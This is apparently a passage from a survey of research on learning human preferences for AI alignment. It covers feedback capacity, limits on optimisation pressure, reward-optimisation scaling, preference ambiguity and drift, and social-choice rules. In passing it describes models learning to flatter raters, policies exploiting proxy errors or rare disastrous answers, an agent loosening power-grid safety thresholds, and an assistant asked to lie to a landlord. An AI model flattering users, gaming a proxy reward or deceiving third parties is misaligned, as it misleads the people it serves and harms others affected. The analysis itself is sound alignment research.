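Marklund and colleagues don't prove that continued learning prevents catastrophe, and they leave the conditions for success to future work. The designer would have to recognise a bad outcome before it happens, using the information she receives, and the system would have to wait for her answer. In the grid example, an agent that loosens the safety thresholds between two updates could cause a blackout before she can correct it.

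Cao's capacity limit for human feedback doesn't rule out this approach, because it doesn't cover a person who answers many questions about the same stable preference. In the proof, the learner bases each decision on a single message, and in the paper's analysis of a dataset, each label concerns a new, independently drawn target. With a million equally likely preference types and answers that carry 0.53 bits each, the lower bound on the loss, which here is the chance of picking the wrong type, reaches zero after 36 independent answers about the same preference.

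Cao pairs this minimum with an upper limit on the loss. The limit contains the term √(KL/2m), where m is the number of labels and KL measures how far training has moved the learner from its prior. The paper shows that, on average, KL is at most m × C plus some further terms, where C is the most information, in nats, that one message can carry about its target. Substituting this maximum for KL cancels m and leaves a term of at least √(C/2). Once C reaches 2 nats (2.9 bits), that term is at least 1, which is the largest possible loss, so the limit is uninformative.

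The capacity needed for a given loss grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of possible targets. Choosing the right one of a million types 90% of the time takes a message of at least 16.9 bits. For preference vectors, this again means that the number of bits needed is proportional to the number of dimensions.

Cao also suggests that once a model has learned as much about the targets as the feedback channel can carry, further training teaches it the quirks of the feedback, such as a rater's weakness for flattery. Cao divides what the model learns from its dataset into information about the targets and everything else, and shows that the channel's capacity limits only the first part. This fits reports of models that flatter their users, but it doesn't prove that more training causes the flattery.

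### Limiting how hard the system optimises

A designer who can supply only a few bits can still benefit from them if the system doesn't optimise the proxy too hard. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. In Theorem 3, the system starts from an even mixture of the best blind policies and chooses a new mixture that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from the starting mixture).

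The number λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the system keeps its starting mixture, and as λ grows it moves towards the policy with the highest proxy reward. Under the theorem, any limit on the information in the proxy, however strict, allows some proxy and some λ for which the system does better than the contemporary value. The only condition is that the blind policies sometimes differ in true value.

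The proof builds such a proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number η and adding random noise. If η is small enough, the proxy contains as little information as the limit requires. As λ rises from zero, the true value at first increases at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough amount of pressure increases the true value.

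Theorem 3 doesn't give the best λ or the size of the gain. The gain may be very small if the proxy has little information, because η is then small too. The proof also assumes that the noise is independent of the true reward. A proxy with a systematic error, such as one that treats every loosened safety threshold as an improvement, could make things worse from the start.

Developers already limit optimisation in similar ways, often by keeping a language model close to its pretrained version during reinforcement learning or by stopping training early. These limits also reduce how useful a system can become. Marklund and colleagues point out that a model trained in this way and then frozen isn't explicitly maximising a reward when people use it. It's an open question whether it might behave as if it were.

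### How much the comparisons can justify

The right amount of pressure depends on how much the designer has told the system. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out this relationship for a model that learns from pairwise comparisons. Each possible answer has an independent true reward, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. A given prompt makes each answer suitable with a probability of p. The system starts from a policy that picks suitable answers without regard to their rewards, and it may move away from this policy by a KL divergence of at most K nats. With M comparisons, the average gain in true reward is at most

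σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

This formula has two limits. A policy that has moved K nats from its start can raise the average of a bell curve by at most σ√(2K), however good its information is. The other limit comes from the comparisons, which include at most 2M different answers, about 2pM of which suit a given prompt. The system has no information about the remaining answers, so it can only expect them to be average. The best of n draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 ln n), and replacing n with 2pM gives nearly the same formula.

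The table shows the results for p = 0.01. The last column gives the divergence at which the two limits are equal. Allowing more divergence than that can't raise the limit on the gain and may lead the system to exploit errors in the proxy.

| Comparisons | Highest possible gain | Useful divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.3σ | 5.3 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 4.5σ | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000,000 | 5.4σ | 14.5 nats |

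Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons raises the limit by only about one standard deviation. Aouad and colleagues also describe a set of comparisons that comes within a factor of √2 of the limit when K and the number of relevant comparisons are large. The set contains every pair among about √(2M) answers, and it works even if people make mistakes at the rate the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

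In their experiments, a language model with 70 billion parameters replaced human judges and defined the true reward. Smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, learned a proxy from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers then used the proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. With the smallest model, a curve proportional to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gain, compared with 80.3% for √M. A curve proportional to log M explained 99.0%, but it fitted significantly worse than √(log M) for the two larger models. The highest gain also grew slowly when simulated mistakes changed a third of the labels.

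The good fit doesn't show that the values of real answers are independent. If they depended on a few shared features, the gain would also level off, because the proxy would become nearly perfect and nothing can beat the best of 8,192 answers. The experiments also used no human judgements. The researchers fixed all the comparisons in advance, so an assistant that chooses its questions might do better.

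Aouad and colleagues assume independent rewards, as in Theorem 1, but their model contains no catastrophe because an answer the system knows nothing about is, on average, as good as the answers it started with. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, an unfamiliar outcome is usually much worse than the result of acting blindly. The milder assumption of Aouad and colleagues is reasonable for a chatbot that picks among answers its pretrained version might have written anyway, but much less safe for an agent that can put a power grid into a state no engineer has seen.

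For the chatbot, limiting the divergence limits the harm as well as the gain. The proof of the σ√(2K) limit also holds if the sign of every reward is reversed, so a policy that moves 2 nats from its start can't lower the average reward by more than 2σ, even if its proxy is completely wrong. This limit on harm assumes that rewards follow a bell curve, in which extremely bad answers are extremely rare. If one answer in a thousand were a disaster with a reward of −1,000σ, a policy could learn to give it every time while moving only 6.9 nats from its start.

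## What can no number of answers settle?

More answers help only if people with different preferences would answer differently. If two candidate preferences give every possible answer the same probability, Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged from the prior, however many answers the assistant collects. The assistant's estimate also can't converge on a fixed vector if the person's preference changes while she is answering, and her answers can't determine how much her preference should count against someone else's. Asking more questions can fix a shortage of information, but these problems require a different kind of data, an assumption or a decision.

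### Wants and mistakes

Suppose a tenant compares hundreds of pairs of flats that differ only in noise and chooses the quieter one every time. The obvious explanation is that she wants quiet and picks what she wants. But she might instead want noise and always pick the wrong flat, or not care and pick the quieter one out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choices, including those she hasn't made yet.

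Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, for what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. So behaviour alone rules out no reward function, even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation. Asking her doesn't help, since answering is also behaviour, and someone who always picks the wrong flat may also give the wrong answer.

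One might hope to rule out the perverse explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and show that this fails. Any pair that fits the behaviour becomes a program for that behaviour once someone adds the short instruction "apply p to R", so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum:

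| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Always produces the observed behaviour | Zero for everything |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

The true pair is probably more complex, because it must include details such as how much more an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally but do not prove it.

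Their result about reversed preferences doesn't depend on the conjecture. Putting a minus sign in front of both parts of the true pair describes a person who has the opposite preferences and always aims for the opposite of what she prefers. Her behaviour is the same, and the description is about as long. If it is 3 bits longer, a prior that halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit favours the true pair by 8 to 1. No observation can change those odds, so the assistant is left with an 11% chance that every weight it has learned has the wrong sign.

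In practice, researchers avoid this problem by assuming a planner. The Bradley-Terry model, for example, excludes a tenant who always picks the wrong flat. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone can't establish them. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, so they must share some such assumptions.

Excluding the absurd cases isn't enough, because ordinary mistakes cause the same problem. If a tenant turns down every flat above a bar, she may dislike noise, or she may overestimate how much it would bother her. Her choices are the same either way, but an assistant meant to make her happy should suggest such flats only if she is overestimating. The Bradley-Terry model would treat her mistake as a dislike of noise. The assistant could ask how she felt about noisy places where she has lived, but it would then have to assume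 that her memories are a better guide than her choices.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, take the planner as known and ask what remains ambiguous with unlimited data. They put reward functions in the same class if unlimited data from a given source couldn't distinguish them. The ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function in the class gives the same result. For a system that has to find the best course of action, the same actions must be optimal under all of them.

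Some differences never affect the recommendation. Multiplying all rewards by ten is one example. Another is potential shaping, which adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here Φ is any function of the state, and γ is the discount on later rewards. What one step adds for arriving in a state, the next step takes away for leaving it. Over a whole course of action, only −Φ of the starting state remains, and this is the same for every plan that starts there.

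Other differences between reward functions are harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose a tenant applies for flats and half of all applications succeed. An assistant that sees only her decisions to apply can learn at most the average value of an application. The table shows three reward functions with the same average.

| Reward if accepted | Reward if refused | Average at 50% acceptance | Average at 90% acceptance |
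|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2 | 4 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| −2 | 10 | 4 | −0.8 |

At a 50% chance of acceptance, applying is the best choice under all three. At 90%, staying at home is the best choice under the third, because it rewards refusal. Skalse and colleagues prove that for a wide range of data sources, including observed behaviour, the learned reward can imply anything about an action once the probabilities of its outcomes change. A system that learns in a simulator and then acts in the real world faces this risk, and so does one powerful enough to change the probabilities itself.

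If the assistant instead asks her to compare being accepted with being refused, it can discard the third reward function at once. Skalse and colleagues show that two data sources reduce the overall ambiguity when each resolves something the other leaves open. They suggest collecting data from several environments, because most sources have similar gaps within a single environment.

If a person makes no mistakes, her comparisons don't reveal how strongly she prefers one option to another. Suppose she prefers flat A to flat B and flat B to flat C. B could be almost as good as A or barely better than C, so her answers don't reveal whether she would rather have B for certain or an even chance of A or C. Error-free comparisons may therefore not determine the best course of action when outcomes are uncertain, even if the environment stays the same. If she makes mistakes at exactly the rate the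 Bradley-Terry model predicts, that rate reveals how much the options differ. Unlimited comparisons of all possible sequences of events, including single steps, then determine the reward of every possible step.

### The same question on another day

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people give the same answer when a question is repeated. Participants chose which of two kidney patients should receive the only available kidney. They could complete up to ten sessions of 60 pairs each over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order.

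In the larger of two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, participants departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time when nearly everybody agreed on the right patient. On three contested pairs, they did so 12% to 14% of the time. Only five people never changed an answer. Boerstler and colleagues give an overall range of 10% to 18% for contested pairs in the two studies. An earlier study that they cite found that 8% to 20% of participants reversed their answers in dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

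Carelessness doesn't explain the reversals well. Participants took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice, and they used a "go back" button in fewer than 2% of cases. Reversals were most common when a participant's fitted weights rated the two patients about equally, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. An assistant that chooses questions with closely matched options may therefore get the least stable answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the benefit of letting an algorithm choose the questions depends on how much a person's preferences and answers vary.

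If the reversals are independent random errors, repetition removes them, and instability is only a shortage of bits.

Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models of the same person agreed about new pairs. Linear models agreed 83% of the time on average. The figure was 89% for simulated participants who followed one fixed rule without error, so fitting a model to 60 answers doesn't explain the remaining six-point difference. Models of different people agreed 78% of the time, which is only five points lower than for models of the same person. That comparison exaggerates how alike different people are, because their models used data from all sessions and so contained less random error.

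*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, gives better evidence of real change. It analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions comparing kidney patients described by eight features. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Models fitted to two different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Independent errors would make the models disagree equally regardless of the gap, so this pattern suggests that some preferences drifted. For participants whose answers and models were both unstable, prediction errors rose over time.

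Some participants' models came to rely on fewer features in later sessions. These participants may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown bored with the survey and looked for a shortcut. An assistant should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but the choices can look identical in both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are a poor guide to how and why people change their minds.

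### Preferences that move

Specifying a preference that keeps changing takes a certain number of bits per week rather than a fixed total. Suppose the weight a tenant gives to quiet changes by a random amount each week, typically a tenth as large as the error in one answer. If the assistant asks her once a week and discounts old answers optimally, its estimate never becomes more accurate than one based on ten or eleven answers about a constant weight. Asking more often would help, but even if the assistant knew today's weight exactly, it would still be uncertain about next week's.

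If the steps follow a bell curve and add a variance of q per week, keeping the squared error in each weight at D takes at least

½ log₂(1 + q/D) bits per weight per week.

When q equals D, this is half a bit, or 7.5 bits a week for 15 dimensions.

It is harder to say what the assistant is measuring if its questions create the preference. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence that this happens. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Their stated preferences depend on the order of the questions and on whether they have to choose, rate or name a price. After choosing, they often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

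Repetition can't average out these effects. Suppose a tenant would not pay £100 more a month for a quiet flat, but would not give up a quiet flat she already had to save £100 a month. Her first answer implies that quiet is worth less than £100 a month to her, and her second implies that it is worth more. She may give both answers consistently for years. The assistant can explain the conflict as a bias, but it then has to decide which answer is biased, which again means choosing a planner.

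The effect of choosing on preferences is a problem for any method that picks questions by expected information, because the assistant then asks about weights it is unsure of. If the tenant is unsure of them too, her answer may form the preference. The assistant will then predict her later choices well, but a different first question could have led to a different and equally accurate posterior. Kanwal and Tran therefore argue that designers should control how a system influences preferences over time, and should check that people endorse the changes on reflection. Their paper is a review and a proposal, and does not test whether such control works.

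### One answer each from a million people

When a system serves many people, asking more of them only partly makes up for asking each person few questions. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one comparison per person is enough to find the average preference vector, but not to find how widely preferences are spread, no matter how many people answer.

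For example, suppose 40% of tenants in each of two cities share one preference. In the first city, 30% care only about living on a quiet street and 30% only about living on a lively one. In the second, 30% care only about having a large flat and 30% only about a small one. People with opposite preferences choose opposite flats, so in each city the 60% split evenly on every question. A survey that asks each tenant one question therefore gets the same percentages in both cities. But a developer who builds only on lively streets will divide the first city and leave 60% of the second indifferent.

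The average preference is the same in both cities, because opposite preferences cancel out. To find it, the survey can offer each tenant a pair of flats that differ in a random direction, then subtract the features of the rejected flat from those of the chosen one. The average of these differences points in the same direction as the average preference.

Asking each person a second question reveals the spread. Suppose each tenant chooses between a slightly larger flat on a lively street and a slightly smaller one on a quiet street, then chooses again with the sizes swapped. In the first city, the divided 60% pick the same street both times, while in the second they switch streets to get the size they want. The percentages for each question are still the same in both cities, and only the pairs of answers differ. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the entire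 distribution of preferences, as does one comparison that also records whether the preference is strong.

These results assume that utilities are linear, that the designer can pose a comparison in any direction, and that each person's two answers stay linked. Preference datasets for language models often drop the annotators' identities, so they don't show which answers came from the same person. Knowing the distribution gives the assistant a correct prior for the next tenant, but it doesn't reveal a particular tenant's preferences, since her two answers carry at most two bits about her.

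### Known vectors and an open choice

Suppose an assistant has perfectly learned the preferences of three housemates. One cares only about light, one only about being close to work, and one only about quiet. Their preference vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so each person's utility is the flat's score on a single feature.

| Flat | Light | Closeness | Quiet | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
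| A | 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 4 | −0.5 |
| B | −3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Flat A has the highest total, Flat B would win a majority vote against either of the others, and Flat C is best for whoever is worst off. Asking the housemates more questions about their preferences over flats would not settle which of these rules to use.

Even the total depends on how the designer scales each person's vector. Giving every vector a length of 1 assumes that all three people care equally strongly. If the designer instead adds Bradley-Terry vectors at their fitted lengths, people who choose more consistently count for more, whether or not they have more at stake.

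Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) compare rules of this kind on real data in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They summarise everything a deployed model does in one impact vector and define a person's welfare as the dot product of that vector with her preferences. Maximising total welfare then means moving the impact as far as possible in the direction of the average preference, but this rule gives people a reason to exaggerate. A random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person picked at random, removes that reason, but in the worst case it achieves almost none of the possible total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that the usual way of training language models on pooled comparisons has the same average effect as answering each prompt as a randomly chosen annotator would, so a developer who uses this method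 has chosen a rule, perhaps without noticing.

One of Wojtowicz and colleagues' datasets contains the preferences of 2,387 annotators over language-model answers. Under the highest-total rule, the random dictatorship and the usual training method, some annotators did worse than if the model had picked answers at random. A fourth rule sets a floor under everyone's welfare, in effect by giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. This rule protected those annotators but lowered average welfare, and a small number of people accounted for most of the loss. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the floors and weights.

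The same choice comes up earlier, when a designer decides whose answers to collect. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who has the budget to collect real answers for only a fifth of the comparisons and has an AI model guess the rest. The model guesses some people's answers better than others'. If the developer aims for the best average accuracy, a group can end up poorly represented even when the budget was large enough to represent it well.

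Their method values a new answer by multiplying the expected gain in accuracy, the weight the developer gives the person, and a factor that favours people whose preferences the data represent badly. In one setting, the same gain counts about four times as much for someone whose accuracy score is 0.6 as for someone at 0.9. When this setting also favoured a designated group, collecting a fifth of the answers closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between training on guesses alone and training on correct answers alone. These training experiments used synthetic people, so the percentages may not hold for real users. The algorithm applies the developer's weights but cannot justify them.

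### Are preferences the right target?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to treating preferences as basic. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which a list of weights loses. People may also have values with no common scale, so that they neither prefer one of two options nor find them equally good.

Suppose a tenant has to choose between a flat near her ageing mother and one near a job she loves, and can't say that either is better. If the two were equal, a £20 rent reduction on one should decide it. It doesn't, so they aren't equal. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each flat a number, and either one number is higher or they are equal. If a survey forces her to choose, she may answer differently on different days, and a Bradley-Terry model will treat the changes as random errors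 in a choice between nearly equal options. Some of the reversals in the kidney studies could have this cause.

A defender of the vector model can answer much of this. The model is linear in its features, and a designer can choose features that capture reasons, such as whether a patient has any children at all. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) does this for kidney allocation. Its models learn how a person simplifies each feature, for example by ignoring it or applying a threshold, and then combine the results, for example with a Bradley-Terry rule. They predict people's choices at least as well as earlier models. For values without a common scale, the assistant can keep a set of vectors and call one flat better only if it scores higher on every vector. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves suggest representations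 of this kind, and they accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values, as people often are when choosing a flat.

The reply is weaker on what an assistant should do with the preferences it has learned. Predicting someone's choices accurately doesn't show that it is right to act on those preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant. The defender can point out that these standards also take bits to specify, and that a rule with many exceptions could take more bits than a preference vector. But the user can't supply all of those bits alone. If a tenant wants her assistant to tell a landlord that she earns more than she does, her answers can establish how badly she wants the flat, but the landlord also has a stake in whether assistants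 lie. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate such standards, which brings back the problem of combining their views.
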